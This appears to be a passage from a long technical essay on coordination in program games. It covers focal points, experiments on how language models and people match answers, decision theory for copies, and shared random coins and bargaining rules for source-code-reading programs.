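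In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld suggested that people have an advantage over AI systems in choosing a convention. Two pedestrians who meet in the United States can both keep right because they know that traffic does. People have had a long time to try out conventions, and the ones that worked have displaced the ones that failed. AI systems that meet for the first time may have no such history, which makes their choices harder to guess.

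Aharon and colleagues use a salience function to describe when a focal point exists. The function scores how much each equilibrium stands out to a player. If both players have the same function and one equilibrium scores highest, it is the focal point. If several tie for the highest score, the players can break the tie by adding a small random number to each score, but both must add the same numbers. If one equilibrium stands out far more to player 1 and another far more to player 2, they have no common focal point, and adding small random numbers doesn't create one.

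Players with different salience functions may still agree on an option that has no symmetric counterpart. Suppose two people look at a row of five boxes from opposite ends and must choose the same one. One person's first box is the other's last, and one person's second is the other's fourth, so only the middle box has the same position for both.

### How well people match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied pure coordination games in the laboratory. People who tried to give the same answer as an unseen partner agreed much more often than people who simply picked an answer. Mehta and her co-authors say an option has primary salience if it appeals to people who are not thinking about the partner, for example because they like it. It has secondary salience for someone who expects the partner to choose it for such a reason and therefore chooses it too.

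Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining focal points*, later tested around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 multiple-choice questions for each city. Under the "pick" instruction, participants just chose an option. Under "guess", they guessed what a randomly chosen partner would choose, and under "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option. The index of agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives an index of about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5.

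Aharon and colleagues gave the same questions to more than 20 language models. They asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orderings of the options. The average index for people and for two families of models was as follows:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam: people** | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| **Amsterdam: Llama models** | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
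| **Amsterdam: Qwen models** | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham: people** | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| **Nottingham: Llama models** | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| **Nottingham: Qwen models** | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People who picked an option without trying to coordinate matched little more often than chance. When people tried to coordinate, the index (the match rate divided by the rate for random choice) rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. With five options, Nottingham's index of 2.18 means that two people match about 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice.

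One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People spread their answers over all five when simply asked to pick one, but overwhelmingly chose Saturday night when they had to guess another person's pick or coordinate with someone. They knew which answer others would find obvious, even when it was not their own favourite.

### How well language models match

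When they were only picking, the models agreed with one another much more than people did, and the instruction to coordinate raised their index by just 0.15 to 0.29. Most of their agreement seems to come from being similar rather than from thinking about a partner. Their advantage also depends on the partner being from the same model family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

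At higher reasoning levels, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B matched no better and sometimes worse. It often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. Models explained that another model would probably do the same, but the experimenters had shuffled the options, so the first option was not the same for every player.

Information about the partner did help. Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham and should choose accordingly. The Llama models' coordination index rose from 2.50 to 2.66, and the Qwen models' from 2.14 to 2.31. On the question about times of the week, the models now chose Saturday night almost every time, with an index of 4.74 out of 5.

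However, a high index shows only that the members of one group agree with each other. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were guessing chose Florida by a large margin. The models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada, when Aharon and colleagues encouraged them to choose the option least like the others. The models' index for guessing was 4.75, compared with 2.77 for people, yet a model and a person would rarely have matched. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. Two authors from different groups can therefore each choose an option that is focal in their own group and still fail to coordinate.

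The main results come from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not apply to current models. The mismatch between groups can occur whenever different things stand out to different groups, regardless of how capable the models are.

### Copies that must act differently

Similarity helps players who need to match but hurts players who need to act differently. Suppose two players win only if one plays A and the other plays B. If both submit the same deterministic program and it can't see which player it is acting for, both copies receive the same input and play the same action, so the players always lose. If each copy independently plays A with probability t, they differ with probability 2t(1 − t), which is never more than 1/2. Two programs that always play opposite actions would win every time.

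Swapping the names of player 2's actions turns this game into pure matching, so the two games differ only in their labels. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied repeated coordination games in which the players have no common labels for their actions. The players can only choose at random in the first round, but once they succeed, they can repeat the choices that worked. With two actions, they have a one-half chance of succeeding in each round, so their first success takes two rounds on average. Three actions can be quicker if the players can see which ones they have tried. If their first choices differ, only one action remains untried, and both can choose it in the next round.

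Oesterheld mentions the same solution on AXRP for two pedestrians who block each other's way. If their positions are symmetric, each should keep choosing a side at random until they pass. A program game is played only once, so the players can't rely on an earlier success.

Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, gave an example in which the copies can be told apart. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

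In Dai's original theory, the agent takes the input that it has received and looks for the best output. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it, the expected utility of output Y on input X is

EU(Y) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a possible history of everything that happens, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent answers X with Y. Copy 1 therefore has to estimate what copy 2 will do if copy 1 plays A. If it expects copy 2 to do the same, both A and B look worthless. If it expects copy 2 to do the opposite, A and B look equally good, and it might as well play A. Copy 2 can reason the same way and also play A, so they get nothing.

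Dai's revised theory has the agent choose a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs before it uses its own input. Let f be such a rule. Its expected utility is

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E),

and the agent applies the best rule to whatever input it has received. In the example there are four rules. Two give both copies the same action and earn nothing. The other two, "1 plays A and 2 plays B" and "1 plays B and 2 plays A", earn $10 for each copy. The agent is indifferent between them, but both copies run the same code and therefore break the tie in the same way. One plays A and the other plays B.

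The original theory can also succeed if the probabilities it is given happen to fit together, for example if copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will play B and copy 2 is sure that copy 1 will play A. But then whoever supplied the probabilities has already solved the problem of which copy plays which action.

The example also applies to programs that can see their player's number. The author should choose a rule for both players rather than an action for her own player. Two authors working separately have no shared code to break the tie between the two good rules. However, pairing 1 with A and 2 with B is an obvious choice because numbers and letters both have a familiar order.

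In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle both kinds of game. They ran 13 models against copies of themselves and told each model only that the other player was running the same model. The copies played once, without communicating, and the experimenters rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination. A score of 1 means the best possible joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 the worst possible joint outcome.

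Several open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 12B, scored above 0 when they had to match and below −0.5 when they had to differ. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to the copies having no player number that would let them take different roles. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better in the games that required different actions. The experimenters did query the copies as players 1 and 2, so these two models may have used those labels.

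### When one outcome is better for both

The payoffs can single out an outcome. In Hi-Lo, where matching on A gives each player 2 and matching on B gives each player 1, the obvious default for a follower program is A. The program will still match an opponent that always plays B. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, people in experiments generally reach the better equilibrium when their interests don't conflict. When all equilibria have the same payoffs, salient labels are very effective. In both cases the players share a ranking of the equilibria.

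In a stag hunt, the better outcome is risky. Each player can hunt a stag, which takes two people, or a hare, which takes one. Both get 4 if they hunt the stag together, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. If a player can't read the other's code and thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, her expected payoff from hunting stag is 4p, so she should hunt stag only if p is at least 3/4.

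A program that reads the other's code can avoid this risk by playing stag only if the other will play stag. One version searches for a proof that the other program plays stag and plays hare if it finds none. Two copies both play stag, by the argument from Löb's theorem. Player 1's payoffs are:

| Player 1's program | Against "always stag" | Against "always hare" | Against the conditional program |
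|---|---|---|---|
| **Always stag** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Always hare** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Conditional** | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Against these three opponents, the conditional program never does worse than either constant program, and it does better than each of them at least once. So the author doesn't need to be 75% sure that her opponent will hunt stag. Two programs that always play hare are still an equilibrium, but neither author has a reason to prefer "always hare" to the conditional program if she might face only these three programs.

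As in the matching game, the program must play stag only if it finds a proof, and hare otherwise. Oesterheld's simulator, with stag as its default, also reaches the good outcome against a copy of itself. Against "always hare", however, it hunts stag alone with probability e, the chance that it plays its default immediately instead of simulating, so it earns only 3(1 − e), or 2.7 if e is 1/10.

The comparison also depends on the opponent not punishing programs for being conditional. Suppose the opponent plays stag against either constant program but hare against anything that reads its code. The proof-searching program plays hare and gets 3, while "always stag" would have gotten 4. The proof-searching program still does no worse than "always hare", because hare yields 3 whatever the opponent does.

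Even that guarantee depends on the payoffs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which a player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag but 2 if both hunt hare. In this game, "always hare" gets 3 against the same punishing opponent, while the conditional program gets 2.

Such an opponent is possible, but in either version of the game, its author gives up a joint stag hunt with every conditional program and gets 0 when she hunts stag against "always hare". DiGiovanni and colleagues make a similar assumption in their work on programs that renegotiate bad outcomes: players are certain that nobody will punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate, since it seems implausible that anyone would treat such a program differently when it has not treated them differently. This assumption is about what other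 authors will write, and being able to read their code doesn't guarantee that it holds.

### Why players choose the better outcome

Standard game theory has trouble explaining why two sensible players would choose A in Hi-Lo, even though the choice seems obvious. Each player should play A if she expects the other to, but her expectation depends on the other's, and the same reasoning supports both playing B. On AXRP, Oesterheld said he was fairly optimistic about games with a single good equilibrium, but that there was no great theory of why players would reach it. He said that people would simply talk it out, and that game theory has no good model of that. He also pointed out that even very capable agents can end up in a bad equilibrium.

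One explanation, which economists call a cognitive hierarchy, starts with a naive player who chooses at random. In Hi-Lo, a player who expects to meet her gets 2 × 1/2 = 1 on average from A and 1/2 from B, so this second player plays A. A third player who expects to meet the second also plays A, and so on. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, the same reasoning leads to the worse outcome. Against a random player, stag is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2 on average and hare is worth 3, so the second player hunts hare, and so does everyone who reasons about her.

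The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden offered a different explanation, called team reasoning, in *Interactive team reasoning* (Bacharach, 1999) and *The logic of team reasoning* (Sugden, 2003). Each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what she will do?" She finds the combination of actions that is best for the two of them and does her part. In Hi-Lo her part is to choose A, and in the stag hunt it is to hunt stag. She doesn't have to predict the other player's action, so she avoids the circular reasoning in which each player's choice depends on what she expects the other to do.

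Team reasoning is risky if only one player does it, since a player who hunts stag because it is best for the team gets 0 if her partner hunts hare. Ordinary players therefore have to trust that their partners are reasoning as a team. The conditional program doesn't need this trust because it hunts stag only after it has proved that the other program will too.

In a pure matching game, team reasoning doesn't settle which letter to play, because the team does equally well whether both players choose A or both choose B. The players can do their parts only if they share a way to pick one of these outcomes, such as a salient label, an ordering rule or a coin flip that both programs can see.

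## Writing a shared coin into two programs

A salient label or a fixed leader is enough for pure matching games, but in the battle of the sexes it gives one player her favourite outcome every time. A shared coin gives both players the same chance of getting their favourite outcome, and the programs still always match.

Private coins can't give the two players equal payoffs as high as a shared coin can. Suppose player 1's program plays A with probability p and player 2's with probability q, independently. Player 1 expects 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and player 2 expects pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). These are equal only if pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), that is, if p + q = 1. Each player then expects 3p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 3/4 when both coins are fair. If both programs instead use the same fair coin and play A on heads and B on tails, each player expects 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/2, twice as much.

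However, a program that tosses a coin while it runs can't show the other program the result. A player could toss the coin beforehand and write the result into her program, but the other player would have to trust her. This is why Mennen's even split between modal agents was not an equilibrium. Player 1 drew the outcome alone and did better by always choosing A.

### Building the lottery from two numbers

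In the 2007 working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues have each player supply half of the randomness. The published version, *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), keeps the construction and its proof. Both versions concern commitment devices, such as programs that read source code, which choose a player's action based on the other player's device.

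Each device in the construction has three parts:

- x, a lottery over the outcomes of the game, such as "both play A with probability 1/2, and both play B with probability 1/2"
- r, a number between 0 and 1
- s, a fall-back action

If the two devices contain different lotteries, each plays its fall-back. If the lotteries are the same, the devices add their numbers and keep only the fractional part. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and play the outcome whose segment contains the result. For the even lottery, both play A if the result is below 1/2 and B otherwise. If player 1 submits 0.37 and player 2 submits 0.81, the sum is 1.18 and its fractional part is 0.18, so both play A.

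If player 1 draws her number uniformly, player 2 can't influence the odds. Suppose player 2 has submitted 0.81. If the numbers from 0 to 1 are placed around a circle, adding 0.81 and dropping the whole-number part moves every point the same distance around it. This rotation doesn't change lengths, so the values of r1 that lead to a given segment have the same total length as the segment. Here both players play A if r1 is at least 0.19 and below 0.69, which has probability 1/2. A different number from player 2 would change which values of r1 lead to A, but not their total length.

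Player 2 is protected in the same way if she draws uniformly, so neither player can bias this joint lottery alone. Each player's protection comes from her own draw, so if player 1 always submitted 0.37 and player 2 knew it, player 2 could submit 0.50 and get B every time.

### What the joint lottery adds

Kalai and colleagues prove that their devices can produce any lottery over outcomes that gives each player at least her minimax value. In the equilibrium, both players submit the same x, draw r uniformly, and draw s from the mixed strategy that punishes the other player most harshly. A player who changes only her r does not change the odds, while a player who changes her x triggers the other player's fall-back and gets at most her minimax value.

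Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover payoffs that need a shared coin. Kalai and colleagues can include them because their players randomise before submitting their programs. The random number is then part of the program's text, where the other program can read it.

The working paper illustrates the difference with two firms that decide whether to enter a market:

| | Firm 2: in | Firm 2: out |
|---|---|---|
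| **Firm 1: in** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Firm 1: out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If each firm enters independently with probability p, each expects p² + 10p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 5/9, where it is 25/9, or 2 7/9. A joint lottery that sends exactly one firm into the market, each with probability 1/2, gives each firm 5. (The published version uses a similar game in which both players get 2 if neither gives way. The best equal payoff from independent randomising is then 3 1/8, and the lottery still gives 5.)

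### When a coin needs punishments

In the entry game, the firm that loses the draw gets 0 but would earn 1 by entering anyway. The lottery works only because the devices punish a firm that submits anything else. In the battle of the sexes, the player who loses the draw has no reason to disobey, because if the coin lands on A, player 2 gets 1 by playing A and 0 by playing B.

The economist Robert Aumann introduced the concept that captures this difference, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. As Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, explain it, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying when the other obeys. If P(a, b) is the probability that the mediator recommends a to a player and b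 to the other, the condition is

sum over b of P(a, b) × u(a, b) ≥ sum over b of P(a, b) × u(a′, b)

for each recommendation a and each alternative a′, where u is the player's payoff.

For the even coin in the battle of the sexes, P(A, A) and P(B, B) are both 1/2. When the mediator recommends A to player 2, the left side is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and the right side is 0. When he recommends B, they are 1 and 0. Player 1's figures are the same with A and B swapped, so the even coin is a correlated equilibrium. A biased coin is also one, because every flip leads to an equilibrium of the original game. In the entry game, when a firm is told "out", the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so the condition fails.

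Forges and Ray also describe a weaker requirement, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player decides before the draw whether to bind herself to its result. In one of their examples, a player who binds herself expects 4 and one who chooses her own action expects at most 8/3, although she would disobey some recommendations if she could hear them before deciding. The entry lottery doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, because a firm that binds itself expects 5, but one that always enters while its rival follows the draw expects 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 10 = 5.5. The entry game, unlike the battle of the sexes, therefore needs devices that respond to a firm that opts out.

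### Turning the construction into code

For the even lottery in the battle of the sexes, the construction becomes a short program. It uses whole numbers from 0 to 99, and "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100:

```
MY_NUMBER = 37
if OTHER_PROGRAM == MY_PROGRAM, ignoring the digits of MY_NUMBER:
    total = (MY_NUMBER + OTHER_NUMBER) mod 100
    if total < 50: play A
    else: play B
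else if MY_INDEX == 1:
    play A with probability 2/3, otherwise B
else:
    play A with probability 1/3, otherwise B
```

Tennenholtz's comparison would not match two copies that contain different numbers, so this program leaves out the number before it compares the texts. It should leave out only digits, because if the field could contain any text, player 2 could write the formula "50 − OTHER_NUMBER" there. The total would then always be 50, and both programs would play B.

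Each author draws her number before she submits the program. Once the programs are running, player 2's program can read player 1's number and work out that the total selects A, but it can't change its own number. It could avoid playing A only if its text contained an instruction to do so, and then the comparison would fail.

The fall-back is different because it should stay hidden. Kalai and colleagues point out that a player whose punishment is random can't draw it in advance, because the other device might respond to the result. They therefore allow only devices that can't react to the other's fall-back. Programs that read source code have no such restriction. Suppose player 1 draws her fall-back in advance, with probability 2/3 for A, and writes the result into her program. If player 2's program fails the comparison, it can still read this action and match it, which earns player 2 an average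 of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. That is less than the 3/2 from the lottery, but twice what the punishment should leave player 2. The program above prevents this by drawing its fall-back while it runs, so the result never appears in its source code.

Authors can also put information other than a number in a program's text for the other program to read. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure buried with equal probability in one of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place and knows whether the treasure is there, and player 2 lives at the second and knows whether it is there. They must choose a place simultaneously, without talking, and they get the treasure only if both go to the right one. Without devices they can succeed at most two times in three, but with devices they always succeed. A player submits a "stubborn" device, which stays at her home, if the treasure is there, and a "flexible"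 device if it isn't. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if it meets a stubborn device and to the third place if it meets another flexible one. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the commitment theorem to games with this kind of private information.

### Loosening the comparison

The even coin needs no punishments in the battle of the sexes, so the program doesn't need to compare the whole text. It could look only for the other program's number, add it to its own, and play A or B depending on the sum.

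Suppose player 1 submits this looser program with a uniformly drawn number. Whatever number player 2 writes, player 1's program plays A half the time and B the other half. Player 2's program can do no better than match it every time, which earns 3/2 on average. A copy of the looser program does that, so two players who both use it and draw their numbers uniformly are in equilibrium. Their programs may differ in layout, variable names and everything else except where the number is and what the total means. The same program would fail in the entry game, where a firm could read the total and enter even after losing the draw.

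The looser program also needs a rule for opponents that contain no number. If it matched their action, player 2 would submit "always B" and earn 2, which is more than the lottery gives her. If it treats a missing number as 0 and plays as usual, "always B" earns her only 2 × 1/2 = 1.

### How many digits, and how random

An even lottery needs just one binary digit from each player:

| | Player 2 writes 0 | Player 2 writes 1 |
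|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes 0** | Both play A: 2, 1 | Both play B: 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 writes 1** | Both play B: 1, 2 | Both play A: 2, 1 |

Kalai and colleagues describe a contract of this kind for a battle of the sexes that pays 3 and 2, with each player submitting a digit in a sealed envelope. Player 1 wants the digits to match and player 2 wants them to differ, so choosing a digit is a game of matching pennies. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5.

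Other lotteries may need a different number of values. Numbers from 0 to 99 can't give A a probability of exactly 2/3, but numbers from 0 to 2 can. Any lottery whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n can be produced with n equally likely values, and the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of n. Kalai and colleagues show that, except in a narrow class of games, no finite set of devices can produce every acceptable lottery exactly, but an author who wants one particular lottery doesn't need them all.

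The author's number must be uniformly random. Suppose player 1's random number generator produces 1 with probability 0.6. If player 2 knows this and writes 0, the digits differ with probability 0.6, so player 2's expected payoff is 1.6 and player 1's is 1.4. An author who suspects her coin is biased can toss it twice, write 0 for heads then tails and 1 for tails then heads, and start again if both tosses are the same. The two orders are equally likely whatever the bias, provided the tosses are independent.

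*Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) gives a method for generators with known biases. In each of many rounds, the method assigns a score to the pair of results. The scores are chosen to average zero as long as one of the two generators works normally, whatever the other does. After enough rounds, the sum of the scores approximately follows a bell curve. The method divides the curve into regions with the desired probabilities and picks the outcome whose region contains the sum. An adversary who controls one generator can shift the odds only slightly, and the designer can make the possible shift as small as desired by adding rounds.

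### Public coins and hashes

The programs could also get their coin from outside. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* defines a correlated program game, in which every program receives a shared sequence of random numbers and a private one. In the battle of the sexes, each player could write a program that says "play A if the first shared number is below 1/2, otherwise play B". Neither program has to read the other's code, and two programs that follow this rule are in equilibrium.

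A program can simulate its partner on the same public number and see which action results, even if the two share no code. It can't do this with private numbers, so the simulators in the correlated program game record a special symbol instead of an action when a simulated program reads its private numbers.

*Dicey Games* (2026), which studies games where only some players share a source of randomness, notes that it is rarely realistic for all players to share one. Two authors who write separately would also have to pick the same source and read it at the same moment. The source should publish its number only after both programs are final. If the authors can see the result first, the one who dislikes it can choose a different source or write a program that always plays her favourite letter.

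A hash function can serve as the shared coin without an outside source. It turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length that looks random, and changing a single character of the text gives an unrelated result. Each program could append player 2's text to player 1's, hash the combined text, and play A if the result is even and B if it is odd. Both programs hash the same combined text, so they get the same result, and neither author has to include a number.

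However, an author who can predict the other's text can manipulate the hash. Suppose player 1 submits a published program unchanged. Player 2 can compute the hash before she submits, and if it is even, she can add a space to a comment and try again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so she needs two on average. If both authors submit the published program unchanged, the hash is the same every time, so whoever wrote that program has effectively chosen the outcome. Player 1 can protect herself by adding a long random comment, but this again requires putting a random number in her text.

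### Late submissions and sealed numbers

Numbers in the text have a similar weakness if one player submits late. If player 2 sees that player 1 has written 0.37, she can write 0.50, which makes the sum 0.87, so both programs play B. The standard model rules this out by assuming the players submit simultaneously, but in practice one file usually arrives first.

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solved this problem for a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice then tosses the coin, she can claim that it landed on tails. Blum instead has Alice choose a secret whole number x and commit to it by sending Bob f(x), where f is a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Bob then guesses whether x is even or odd, and Alice reveals x so he can check. This works if f(x) gives Bob no clue about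 whether x is even and if no other number has the same f(x), since Alice could otherwise change her answer.

Blum wasn't sure that such a function exists, so his full protocol relies on the difficulty of factoring. Bob multiplies two large primes of a suitable kind and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks a random number x and sends back the remainder when x² is divided by n. Several numbers give this same remainder, half of one type and half of another, and Bob can't tell from it which type Alice chose. He guesses the type, and Alice reveals x. To cheat, she would need a number of the other type that gives the same remainder, and finding one would let her factor n. Blum considered 160-digit products safe for at least five years. Researchers have since factored numbers of that size, so a modern version would need larger ones.

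Kalai and colleagues suggest a simpler way to seal one binary digit. A player publishes a large number that is the product of two primes if her digit is 0 and of three if it is 1, and she reveals the factors after both players have signed. Hashes are also common, but Algorand's *Flipping a Coin Using Hashing*, a tutorial for blockchain developers, warns against hashing only the result of a coin flip, because the other person can hash both possible results and see which hash matches.

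In a program game, each author can commit to her whole program by publishing a hash of its text. Once both hashes are public, the authors submit their programs and check them against the hashes. If everything in a program except a two-digit number is standard, the other author can hash all 100 versions and find the right one. Each author should therefore also include a long random string, which the programs must ignore, along with the number, when they compare source code.

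A player may still refuse to open her seal after she sees that she has lost. Blum foresaw this and included a judge who could force either party to complete the protocol. The battle of the sexes may not need a judge. If a missing program counts as a mismatch, player 2 gets 0 by withholding hers and 1 by letting both play A. But if refusing led to a new draw, she would refuse until she won. The entry game needs some means of enforcement if a refusal makes both firms fall back on entering, because the loser of the draw then gets 1 by refusing and 0 by completing the protocol.

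### Agreeing on the lottery

These coins all give a fair draw only if both authors have written the same rule. In the construction with three-part devices, players who submit different lotteries play their fall-backs, even if both drew their numbers honestly. Disagreement about what the total means is worse in the looser program, because the players mismatch every time if player 1's program treats a total below 50 as A and player 2's treats it as B.

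Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that their construction "requires substantial coordination in order to achieve anything but minmax play". In the published version, they compare it to a buyer and a seller in a real estate office who each pick a contract to sign from a large stock, and the sale goes through only if they pick the same one. They think the two would probably pick the same contract if they could talk first, but find it hard to imagine this happening otherwise.

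The working paper also suggests a default lottery, which each player could adopt by committing to "the default" and submitting only a random number. The default would presumably give each player at least her minimax value and maximise some quantity, such as the sum of the payoffs. In Hi-Lo, maximising the sum would select the outcome where both play A. In the battle of the sexes, the payoffs add up to 3 whether both play A or both play B, so every lottery over these two outcomes has the same expected sum, including those that always pick A or always pick B.

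## Choosing between outcomes that favour different players

Symmetry can determine a lottery between the two coordinated outcomes in the battle of the sexes, which adding up the payoffs can't do. Swapping the two players and also swapping the labels A and B leaves the payoff table unchanged. Suppose a rule depends only on the payoffs, not on how the players are numbered or the actions are labelled, and it assigns probability p to both playing A and 1 − p to both playing B. After the swap, it must assign probability p to both playing B. But the table hasn't changed, so it must also still assign that outcome probability 1 − p. These two probabilities must be equal, so p = 1/2.

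The argument requires swapping both the players and the strategies, because swapping the players alone would change the payoffs at A to (1, 2). Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017), who study when theorists may treat players and strategies as interchangeable, warn that one cannot establish symmetries between strategies separately from those between players. The argument must also assume that the programs always match, because the mixed equilibrium treats the players alike too. That equilibrium gives each player 2/3, whereas the even lottery gives each 3/2.

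An author can use the players' names to choose an outcome. "Player 1 gets her favourite" is a workable convention if both programs follow it. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) report in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* that experiments have found people using similar cues to coordinate, such as each other's gender or which player the instructions describe as moving first. The symmetry argument shows only that the payoffs give player 2 no reason to accept such a convention over its reverse.

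The even lottery gives both players equal chances, but after the draw one has 2 and the other has 1. The only equal outcome in the table is a mismatch, which gives both players nothing, so an author who insisted on equal payoffs after the draw would lose the whole gain from coordinating. People seem willing to accept equality before the draw. Isoni and colleagues cite older experiments in which pairs bargained openly over lotteries, and their agreements tended towards equal expected earnings.

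### When the game is lopsided

Symmetry no longer helps if player 1 cares more about the choice than player 2 does, as in this game:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both play A with probability p and both play B otherwise, player 1 expects 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and player 2 expects p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Every p from 0 to 1 is efficient, because raising p helps player 1 and hurts player 2.

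The simplest rule keeps the fair coin, p = 1/2. Another equalises the expected payoffs, 1 + 3p and 2 − p, by setting p = 1/4. A third maximises their sum, 3 + 2p, by setting p = 1, so it always picks A.

Two further rules come from bargaining theory, where they start from a disagreement point, the payoffs that the players get if they reach no agreement. Suppose that each player would then insist on her own favourite, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the best gain that each could hope for. Player 1's best payoff is 4 and player 2's is 2, so the condition is

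(1 + 3p)/4 = (2 − p)/2,

which gives p = 3/5. Each player then gets 70% of her best payoff. The Nash bargaining solution (which has nothing to do with Nash equilibrium except its inventor) maximises the product of the two gains. Here the product is

(1 + 3p)(2 − p) = 2 + 5p − 3p².

Its slope, 5 − 6p, is zero at p = 5/6.

| Rule | Chance of A | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
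| **Equal payoffs** | 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| **Equal chances** | 1/2 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 3/5 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| **Nash** | 5/6 | 3.50 | 1.17 |
| **Greatest sum** | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

In the original game, with payoffs of 2 and 1, the first four rules all give p = 1/2 and the greatest-sum rule allows any p. Here all five rules give different values of p. Each rule in the table is better for player 1 and worse for player 2 than the one above it.

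### What the rules take for granted

A utility function records how one player ranks lotteries. Multiplying all her payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change that ranking, so many theorists want a rule for choosing between outcomes to give the same result after the multiplication.

Dividing player 1's payoffs by 4 doesn't change either player's preferences, but it changes what both rules choose. Both playing A now gives (1, 1), and both playing B gives (1/4, 2). The equal-payoffs rule used to pick A only a quarter of the time and now always picks it. The greatest-sum rule used to always pick A and now always picks B, because 2.25 is more than 2. Both rules assume that a unit of payoff to one player is worth the same as a unit to the other. That may be tolerable when the payoffs are dollars and the players are similar people, but two programs with different goals have no common unit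 of payoff.

Dividing player 1's payoffs by 4 doesn't change the p that the other three rules give. Equal chances uses only the players' rankings of A and B, which also means that it ignores how much player 1 has at stake. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition, player 1's payoff and her best payoff are both divided by 4, so their ratio stays the same. The Nash product is divided by 4 for every p, so the same p maximises it.

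Removing some options makes their remaining assumptions easier to see. If no lottery may give A a probability above 5/6, the Nash solution stays at 5/6, because the option with the largest product is still available. But player 1's best possible payoff drops from 4 to 3.5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from 3/5 to 10/19. This change is reasonable if a player's claim should depend on what she could have had, but not if unchosen options are irrelevant.

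One way to choose an outcome is to put both players' utility functions on a common scale and maximise their sum. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers this approach for agents in distant parts of the universe who want to cooperate without communicating. He shows that they reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, but he argues against setting the weights by normalising the utility functions, because some agents may end up worse off than with no compromise.

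Another drawback of a weighted sum is that, in the lopsided game, no set of weights can single out a lottery such as p = 3/5. If player 2's payoffs count three times as much as player 1's, both playing A scores 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 and both playing B scores 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, so every lottery between them also scores 7. With any other ratio of weights, the sum is highest either when both play A for certain or when both play B for certain.

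### Where disagreement leads

The disagreement point matters as much as the choice of rule. The (0, 0) above assumes that both players insist. But programs of Tennenholtz's kind punish instead, which holds the players to their minimax values. Player 2 punishes hardest by playing A with probability 1/5, which leaves player 1 with 0.8. Player 1 punishes hardest by playing A with probability 2/3, which leaves player 2 with 2/3. The Nash product becomes

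(1 + 3p − 0.8)(2 − p − 2/3) = (0.2 + 3p)(4/3 − p).

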